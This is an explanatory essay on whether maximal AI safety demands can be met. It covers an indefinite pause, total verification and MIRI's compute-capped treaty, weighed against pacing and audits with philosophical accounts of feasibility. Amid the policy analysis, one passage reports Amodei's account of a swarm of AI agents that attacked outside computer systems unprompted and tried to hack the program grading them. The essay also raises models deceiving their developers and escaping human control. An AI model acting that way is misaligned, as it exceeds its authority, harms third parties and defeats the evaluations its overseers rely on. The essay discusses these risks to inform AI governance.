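# Whether maximal AI safety demands, such as an indefinite pause or total verification, can be met and what follows if they cannot

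## The demands and the smaller measures they compete with

Maximal AI safety demands are proposals that accept no remaining risk from advanced AI. Their supporters ask for an indefinite halt to development, inspections that would catch every violation of such a halt, or proof that a system is safe before anyone builds it. Researchers and campaigners have pressed for versions of all three since 2023. These demands compete for political support with partial measures meant to reduce the risk rather than eliminate it, such as outside audits, waiting periods or limits on the computing power used for AI research.

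A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It is a popular measure for regulation because the operations run on specialised chips, which governments can count. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute limit permits stronger models over time. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned in June 2026 that AI systems could be designing and training their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct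 or stop AI systems that act against human interests.

### What campaigners have asked for since 2023

The public argument grew quickly after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its more than 31,000 signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that nobody was proposing to stop AI research in general or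 to withdraw products already on the market.

The letter called for a pause of only six months, but its demand for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" was ambitious. A footnote to that phrase cites international principles under which AI must not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker standard. The letter does not explain how labs would meet either standard in six months.

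Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over time to offset algorithmic progress. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, Yudkowsky wanted members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear exchange. He clarified two days later that he meant the risk that the other side would retaliate, and was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first.

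He wanted a long halt because he expected the safety work to take a long time. The field had needed more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long. He also thought that if the first serious attempt failed, nobody would be alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky did not ask for perfect safety, only for safety in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", and he called the six-month pause better than none. In his clarifications to the article, he also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, the best-known maximal demand in the field, though he considered it necessary. MIRI has since drafted a treaty along similar lines and concedes in its summary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the halt could last decades.

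The campaign group PauseAI has made the idea a standing policy. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop training general systems above the level of GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. A system is above that level if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if it takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or if its developers can expect it to outperform GPT-4. An international agency similar to the one for atomic energy would approve large training runs, but would approve those above the threshold only if the developer could guarantee safety. If the problem of aligning AI with human intentions turns out to have no solution, the group writes, "we should never allow training of such systems".

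Frontier models passed GPT-4 long ago, so the 2024 text, read literally, would now forbid the training of practically every commercially important new general-purpose model. Perhaps for that reason, PauseAI (2025) opened a later version by calling for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", without naming GPT-4. But in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, PauseAI insists that nobody should lift the pause until it is actually safe to continue, which would make it permanent if safety turns out to be unachievable.

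The most widely signed demand came in October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The broad coalition included the Duke of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). More than 134,000 people have now signed.

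The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The text supports both readings, because how long the prohibition lasts depends on whether scientists could ever reach the required consensus. It also does not specify who would declare that consensus or how much public support counts as strong. The institute published a US poll with the statement, in which 64% of respondents said that developers should wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable. The poll is evidence of support for the prohibition, but it provides little evidence of what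 the public would need to see before agreeing to lift it.

The demand has now reached the US Senate. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition from September 2026, urges senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and also calls for a pause on advanced AI development. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that calls for a halt were growing again in late November, after the head of Meta announced that superintelligence was arriving.

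The proposals often grouped together as "the pause" differ greatly in what they would stop and when they would end. Under the 2025 statement, a lab could keep training better models as long as they fell short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's version would stop that lab today and close its data centres. The 2025 demand is much easier to accept because it is narrower, but nobody knows how to locate its line in advance. Yudkowsky worried in 2023 that a lab could cross a critical threshold without noticing, and a prohibition that starts at superintelligence is more exposed to that problem than one that starts at a set number of FLOP. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months, PauseAI and the 2025 signatories set conditions that may never be met, and Yudkowsky named no formal condition. An indefinite pause usually means a halt to frontier development that has no fixed end and lifts only when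 a stated condition is met, and PauseAI's proposal is the clearest example.

### Two meanings of verification

The phrase "total verification" conflates two kinds of certainty. One is certainty that nobody is breaking the rules. Compliance verification, which checks that parties to an agreement do what they promised, deals with companies, governments and data centres. PauseAI's list of methods includes tracking GPUs, rewarding whistleblowers, monitoring energy use, tracing money, and inspecting data centres and chip factories.

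The other is certainty that a system is safe, which requires studying the model itself. The 2023 signatories wanted safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and PauseAI wants a guarantee. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, set about as strong a standard as anyone has proposed when he asked, at the launch of the 2025 statement, for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misaligned goals or malicious use.

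Better checks on compliance do very little to establish whether a model is safe, and better evidence of safety does very little to establish compliance. Inspectors who could see inside every data centre on Earth would still not know whether the next model will deceive its developers, and a flawless proof about one company's model would not help them detect a secret training run elsewhere. A halt that lasts "until it is safe" needs compliance checks while it is in force and evidence of safety before it can end. Developers could evade the halt if the checks were too weak, and it would never end if the evidence never became good enough.

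### The pacing position of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made a smaller request in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September 1,386 of them had signed it, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI development.

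The open letter asks for tools that could, as Fortune (2026) described them, slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but it does not call for using them yet. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". OpenAI, in an official response that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said pacing might be needed "at some point in the future". The signatories went to the government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the letter but warned that "a bad implementation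 can make things worse".

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it more exactly as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. On that definition, an indefinite pause is the extreme case, because it keeps developers from reaching that level for as long as the condition for lifting the pause is unmet.

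Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies have to slow down now. A pause "made little sense" to him in 2023 because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

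Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first, he wrote, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could seize the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support this forecast.

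His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to confirm that the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. He specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

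The argument about extra time counts against a halt in 2023 but not against one today, since the models that Amodei calls a gold mine for research would still be there to study if all frontier training stopped tomorrow. His objection to a halt now has to rest on something else. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

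Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If an extra year or two would help a lot, pacing may be enough. Eli Lifland doubts this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project. He expects that very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown such as his group's Plan A, and resume as slowly as competition allows if the talks failed. His proposal falls just short of a maximal demand because the pause can end without anyone having shown that AI is safe.

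Amodei's competitors received his September essay well. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down. Karpf (2026) was more critical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's own statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" lends some support to Karpf's case. This is a reason to want someone other than the leading company to set the pace, though it doesn't show that pacing is a bad idea. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for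 pacing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

Several smaller measures have been proposed, and some include elements of a pause. *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models and could pause development where the risks are unacceptable. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with state power to block or reverse their deployment (summarised in Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). His November essay adds speed limits intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

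| Proposal | Kind | What it would do | Length or exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter, Future of Life Institute | Demand | Stop training above GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Worldwide halt, Yudkowsky in TIME | Demand | Stop all large training runs, military ones included | Indefinite, no formal condition |
| Pause until safe, PauseAI | Demand | Stop training above GPT-4 unless safety is guaranteed | Possibly never |
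| 2025 superintelligence statement | Demand | Prohibit superintelligence only | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Pause during talks, Lifland | In between | Stop AI research and development while states negotiate | A slowdown deal, or failed talks |
| Audit treaty, *New AI safety treaty paper out* | In between | Audit models and pause development if needed | Pauses only for unacceptable risk |
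| Release testing, Ryan on Amodei | Partial measure | Test large models and block unsafe ones | Standing rule |
| Embedded evaluators, Amodei | Partial measure | Give outsiders employee-like access to labs | Standing commitment |
| Speed limits, Amodei | Partial measure | Prevent full recursive self-improvement | Standing rule |
| Pacing tools, *Pacing the Frontier* | Partial measure | Build the means to slow down later | No slowdown until someone uses them |

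## What it means for a safety demand to be feasible

Critics of a halt to frontier AI usually call it infeasible, which is hard to assess because the word covers several claims. They may mean that a halt is impossible, that nobody has the tools to enforce one yet, that it would fail even if governments tried, that governments won't try, or that it would last only a few years. Each claim needs its own evidence, and solving one problem may not solve another. Better inspection tools, for instance, will not persuade a government that has no interest in stopping.

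| Claim about a halt | What bears on it | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible at all | Logic and the laws of nature | Nothing |
| Present tools are good enough | Engineering, budgets, trained staff | Research and spending |
| It would work if governments tried | Tests of enforcement, similar agreements | Better design |
| Governments will try | Politics and rivalry between states | Persuasion, incidents, offers from other states |
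| It would last | Incentives to cheat, changes of government | Penalties, rewards, a shorter term |

### From possible to likely

Political philosophers paid feasibility little attention until Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) remarked in *Political Feasibility* that nobody had explored it systematically. Roughly, they call a state of affairs feasible if people could bring it about. They develop this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible if no hard constraint rules it out. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if the agent pursuing it would be more likely to succeed by trying, given the soft constraints.

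Hard constraints are limits that no agent can break, such as the laws of logic and nature. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) says that an outcome O passes the binary test of feasibility if P(O | A) > 0, meaning that some available action A gives it a chance of happening. A halt passes, since developers could switch off their training runs tomorrow. A demand for powerful AI with no risk may well fail. Amodei writes in his November essay that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small.

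Some hard constraints are temporary. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a construction project that cannot continue now because it has reached the absolute limit of its budget or workforce, but might be able to next year. Hamlin similarly separates what is feasible in principle from what is feasible given present knowledge. The laws of nature always allowed space flight, for example, but it was infeasible given what people knew in the early twentieth century. Likewise, if inspectors had no way to detect a training run spread over many small sites, complete verification would be infeasible in 2026 but might be feasible by 2030. Hamlin adds that a goal nobody can reach yet can still guide research, as when scientists look for a vaccine against a disease they cannot eradicate. The lab employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development wanted this kind of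 research.

Lawford-Smith thinks the binary test is of little use in politics, because nearly everything that people seriously propose passes it. She prefers to ask how feasible an outcome is, and measures this as P(O | best A), the probability of the outcome given the best action available. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, lower that probability without reducing it to zero, and people can weaken them over time. She also points out that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, which is how many supporters of maximal demands reason.

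Brennan and Southwood (2007) argue in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* that an action is feasible if the agent would have a reasonable chance of success on trying. They use two cases to distinguish feasibility from possibility and likelihood. Someone with no medical training could carry out a delicate brain operation without breaking any law of nature, but nobody would call that feasible. Going to his daughter's hockey game is feasible for a lazy father, even if he will almost certainly stay in bed and read the paper. By this standard, a halt to AI development is feasible if it would probably work once governments made a serious attempt, however unlikely they are to make one.

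Success also has to last. Lawford-Smith treats an outcome as feasible for a given length of time, so a six-month pause and an indefinite one need separate estimates even if their rules are identical. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year. It would then have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A group that expects the safety work to take decades therefore needs an agreement with a much lower yearly risk of collapse than a group that wants two extra years.

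### Whether unwillingness is a constraint

If feasibility assumes that the agent tries, it depends heavily on who the agent is. Lawford-Smith treats other people's motivation as a soft constraint on a project but doesn't count the agent's own. On this view, letting North Koreans leave is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, but taking them in is hardly feasible for Australia, because Australia would need Kim to let them go. Similarly, a halt on American training runs could be quite feasible for the US government but much less feasible for a campaign group that has to persuade the government.

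*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) makes the same point about American healthcare. A senator can make reform more likely just by voting for the bill, but campaigners first have to change the minds of voters and politicians. Silva counts hostility to reform as a soft constraint because persuasion and political trade-offs can get around it.

A worldwide halt raises a further difficulty because "the world" is not an agent. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some way of making decisions together. She declines to call global carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could do its part, as she thinks this would ignore how hard collective action is. Southwood replies in *The feasibility issue* that many of the most important political questions are about whether a disunited collection of people can become something more unified. His point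 seems to fit AI better, since much of the dispute over a halt is about whether rival governments could ever form a body able to decide on one and enforce it. A definition that requires this body to exist already can't help answer that question.

Some critics also make a moral version of the argument, that it is pointless to demand what people are unwilling to do. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, rejects this. He grants that people are not required to do what they can't do, but argues that unwillingness does not excuse them. His example is Bill, who is too selfish to bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside. Bill is still required to stop, and would be even if everyone were like him. By the same reasoning, governments might be obliged to halt AI development even if all of them were certain to refuse.

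Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, explicitly defends standards of justice rather than practical proposals, so his argument helps campaigners less than they might hope. In the earlier article he calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. He illustrates the difference with Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. It doesn't follow that he ought to accept. Likewise, governments may have a duty to pass and enforce a halt without having a duty to pass one they will not enforce. Economists know the general problem as the theory of second best: when one part of a good package is missing, the other parts may no longer be worth having. A maximal demand can therefore correctly state what governments owe the public and still be bad legislation.

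Other philosophers think Estlund gives motivation too little weight even in the moral argument. *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* argues that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands of people who have made a good-faith effort to overcome it. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* makes the related objection that any definition of feasibility that assumes agents try will miss the obstacles that keep them from trying. Southwood gives the example of a champion swimmer with a pathological fear of jellyfish. The swimmer could easily rescue a drowning person if he tried, but there is no chance he will enter the water.

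A government that refuses to halt AI is probably more like the lazy father than the frightened swimmer, in the respect that matters for a campaign. Governments refuse for reasons, chiefly the fear that a rival will carry on, and evidence and offers can change those reasons in a way they can't change a phobia. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026, expects that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. He also warns that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling.

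The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe report that too many of the people they spoke to, including politicians and investors, thought stopping AI would be great but infeasible, and so asked for something smaller in public. If that is common, politicians hear from fewer supporters of a halt than there are, and some of the missing political will results from the belief that a halt is infeasible.

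Political will thus constrains a campaign, but the campaign can also change it. How far it can change is an empirical question, and the possibility of change doesn't justify a high estimate. Lawford-Smith says that if we have no influence over an agent and no reason to expect him to act, "it would be foolish to rely upon his acting in that way".

### Amodei's "infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei made the best-known recent use of the word when he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence that AI could be developed safely.

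Daniel Guillery, in a doctoral thesis on feasibility, finds that "feasible" can be made more precise in many ways, each of which holds different facts fixed. The article *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) concludes that anyone who calls a policy politically infeasible should be ready to name the specific constraint, a practical lesson that applies well to Amodei's sentence.

Amodei's three reasons are all arguments that stopping AI development would be undesirable, and at best one of them partly supports the claim that it is infeasible. He can't mean that stopping is impossible, since he says his own company would do it. The most charitable reading is that authoritarian governments would carry on, which would be a soft constraint on anything democratic governments or American labs attempt. But he writes that authoritarian states *must not* build AI first, which is a reason why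 stopping would be bad. His other two reasons, the benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely, also count against wanting a halt and don't bear directly on whether one would work.

People often make this mistake. Southwood notes that we tend to judge a thing infeasible because we think it wrong, or because we have substituted a harder version of it without noticing, as when someone dismisses a carbon-neutral economy after imagining one without higher petrol prices. The equivalent here would be a pause in which the United States keeps its full lead over China. Some philosophers do define the feasible as whatever can be achieved without undue sacrifice, and Amodei's word would be correct on their definition, but "infeasible" would then mean little more than "undesirable".

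Amodei's own programme of new legislation and coordination with China also requires unwilling parties to cooperate. If the reluctance of others were enough to make a policy infeasible, much of his programme would be infeasible too. He needs to treat feasibility as a matter of degree and argue that a halt is much less likely to succeed than pacing. That is plausible, because a halt requires more of every party, but showing that the difference is large requires evidence about each policy.

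Anthropic can end its own training runs without anyone else's agreement, so its promise to stop is feasible in almost every sense, provided that its leaders keep to it. This is consistent with the claim that a worldwide halt is infeasible. Carlsmith calls such a step "dropping out of the race" and notes that a developer might take it simply because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else then does so. The effect on total risk could be small. Fudan University, summarising a report on how a pause might work, explains that a lab that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims.

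The promise shows how the two halves of Amodei's claim depend on each other. If Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was out of reach, it would lose most of the case for "undesirable", because people would get few lasting benefits from a system they could not control. The claim of infeasibility would still stand, and it would matter far more than it does now. Carlsmith complains that people who accept that such a scenario is realistic but still oppose restraint are in effect saying that "our plan is to die". The outlook may be somewhat less bleak, since evidence strong enough to stop Anthropic would probably also sway some rivals and governments.

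### Comparing a maximal demand with a partial measure

A campaign with limited time and political influence has to choose which demands to press for. Comparing the expected reduction in risk from each demand helps show what that choice depends on. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Risk of catastrophe with no new measure | 30% |
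| RM | Risk if governments meet the maximal demand | 5% |
| RP | Risk under the partial measure | 20% |
| q | Chance that pressing for the maximum succeeds | 0.1 |
| p | Chance that pressing for the partial measure succeeds | 0.6 |
| f | Chance that a failed maximal campaign still yields the partial measure | Unknown |
| b | Chance that a failed maximal campaign yields a harmful version | 0 or 0.2 |
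| d | Risk that the harmful version adds | 5 points |

The expected gains are:

Pressing for the maximum: q(R0 − RM) + (1 − q)[f(R0 − RP) − b·d]

Pressing for the partial measure: p(R0 − RP)

Here q is the feasibility of the maximal demand for the campaign, in Lawford-Smith's scalar sense, with governments' reluctance included as a soft constraint. It is roughly the chance that governments adopt the demand multiplied by the chance that it then works and lasts. If those chances were 0.2 and 0.5, q would be 0.1. Feasibility in Brennan and Southwood's sense covers only the second chance, so a halt can be feasible in their sense and still have a very low q. Persuasion raises the chance of adoption, while better enforcement mostly raises the chance that the halt works and lasts. A halt that is adopted and then fails counts as a failure, and may be one of the harmful versions.

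With the invented numbers, pressing for the partial measure removes 0.6 × 10 = 6 percentage points of risk on average. The maximal demand would remove 25 points if met, but with a 10% chance of success that averages only 2.5. Pressing for it therefore removes more risk than pressing for the partial measure only if failed campaigns contribute more than the other 3.5 points. Campaigns fail 90% of the time, and each failure removes an average of 10f points if b is zero, so 9f must exceed 3.5, which means f must exceed about 0.39. If failed campaigns also have a 20% chance of producing a harmful version that adds 5 points of risk, this adds 0.9 points on average and f must exceed about 0.49.

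In general, the maximal demand does better when:

f > [p(R0 − RP) − q(R0 − RM)] / [(1 − q)(R0 − RP)] + b·d / (R0 − RP)

When q is very small, the first term is close to p. Someone who thinks a halt has almost no chance should therefore ask whether demanding one is more likely to produce the partial measure than asking for that measure directly. With the invented numbers and no harmful versions, f would have to be nearly 0.6. A modestly more optimistic q of 0.2 lowers the threshold for f from 0.39 to about 0.13. Making the halt perfect, with RM at zero instead of 5%, would lower it only to 0.33.

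The value of the partial measure matters even more. Suppose a campaigner agrees with every number above except RP, and thinks audits and waiting periods would cut the risk only from 30% to 28%. Pressing for them would then be worth 1.2 points, and the maximal demand would be worth more even if a failed campaign achieved nothing. Two people can therefore agree that a halt has a 10% chance and still disagree about what to ask for. Different estimates of RP probably explain much of the disagreement between those who want a halt and those who want pacing.

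The comparison treats the two campaigns as alternatives, although one group can press for a halt while another presses for audits. Hamlin calls the difficulty co-feasibility. Two actions may each be feasible alone but not together, for example because both need the same few weeks of a legislature's time. Silva advises assessing each goal separately first and then seeing which combinations the available resources allow. The second step is uncertain for AI safety campaigns, because a demand for a halt might make audits look moderate or might discredit anyone who proposes them.

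It also covers a single attempt, while q changes over time. A campaign that fails this year may win supporters who can help after the next serious incident, or it may cause a backlash that lowers q for years. Partial measures can also change q. Inspectors who learn to audit training runs under a modest law would make a later halt easier to enforce, though the same law might persuade politicians that they have done enough.

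The formula counts only risk, so the harm from delaying AI's benefits has to be weighed separately. The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith is most worried that international restraint could concentrate power or cede ground unwisely to authoritarian states. A reader who shares that worry can include those outcomes in all three risk figures, which might make RM much higher than 5%.

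Perhaps the formula's most important omission is that its quantities depend on one another. Governments are most likely to accept a halt if the evidence of danger becomes overwhelming, and the risk of carrying on would probably be higher than average in that case. If R0 were 50% in the cases where the campaign succeeds, the first term of the formula would be 4.5 points instead of 2.5. If the partial measure still removed 10 points in every case and there were no harmful versions, the threshold for f would fall from 0.39 to about 0.17.

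## Whether a halt could hold technically

The chance that a halt works once governments have adopted it is one of the two factors in q. The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, and again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference. Lifland calls it Plan S and treats it as an alternative to his group's Plan A. The treaty is specific enough to test with arithmetic, though Scher and his colleagues describe many of the numbers as best guesses.

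### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency it could change a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Members would sell AI chips to each other and normally refuse to sell them to outsiders, which would give countries a practical reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept the rules through a side arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections.

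The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see all the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover post-training, the further training of an existing model. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

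MIRI set its main limit on training compute slightly below the amount used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The chip rules would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, owners would have to switch them off. The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. On optimistic but realistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

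The treaty would also restrict research, which MIRI calls controversial and normally a bad idea. Scientists could not work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, or more efficient AI chips, unless the technical body allowed it under supervision. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. MIRI thinks enforcement is feasible because few people do critical work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical.

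A member that suspects another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days or ask for an inspection of the suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But because that decision also requires consensus, the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its intelligence services. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed.

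The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its covered clusters. MIRI leaves open the conditions for lifting the restrictions, but suggests they might include a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once, so it sketches a route in six stages:

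1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds it safely.

The stages have no dates. The limits on training take effect only at the fourth stage, so AI would keep improving during the first three, and slow negotiations would make it harder for the treaty to work.

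The authors judge, and MIRI repeated in the 2026 proceedings, that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They add that progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

"Today" meant 2025, and one assumption behind the judgement now looks weaker. In August 2025 existing models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so MIRI concentrated on preventing the training of new ones. It warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would also have to control what trained models are used for, which is more invasive. Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, suggests that models are close to that point or have already reached it.

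### Why compute is the point of control

Governments can count chips far more easily than data, methods or skilled people because so few companies make chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the main calculations. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips require. China is building its own supply chain, but MIRI still considers monitoring production quite feasible.

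Large clusters are also hard to hide once installed. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. It needs transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can see. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but it is unsure about sites with 1,000. A thousand H100s would draw only about 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district.

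| H100s at one site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |

The times to 10^24 FLOP and the judgements about detection come from MIRI, and the times to 10^26 follow from the same assumptions. A developer that needs 10^26 FLOP must either use a site that intelligence services would probably notice or wait for years. One that needs only 10^24 can finish in under two weeks at a site those services might miss. The treaty therefore works much better while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train.

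### How a fixed cap erodes

Algorithmic progress lowers that requirement. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. MIRI assumes that g is 3, in line with historical trends. Under a fixed cap, effective training could then still grow by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, which would make the five-year factor 6^5, or 7,776.

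The smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If research continued, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one to keep their initial level of assurance, within about two and a half years at the threefold rate or a year and a half at the sixfold rate. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

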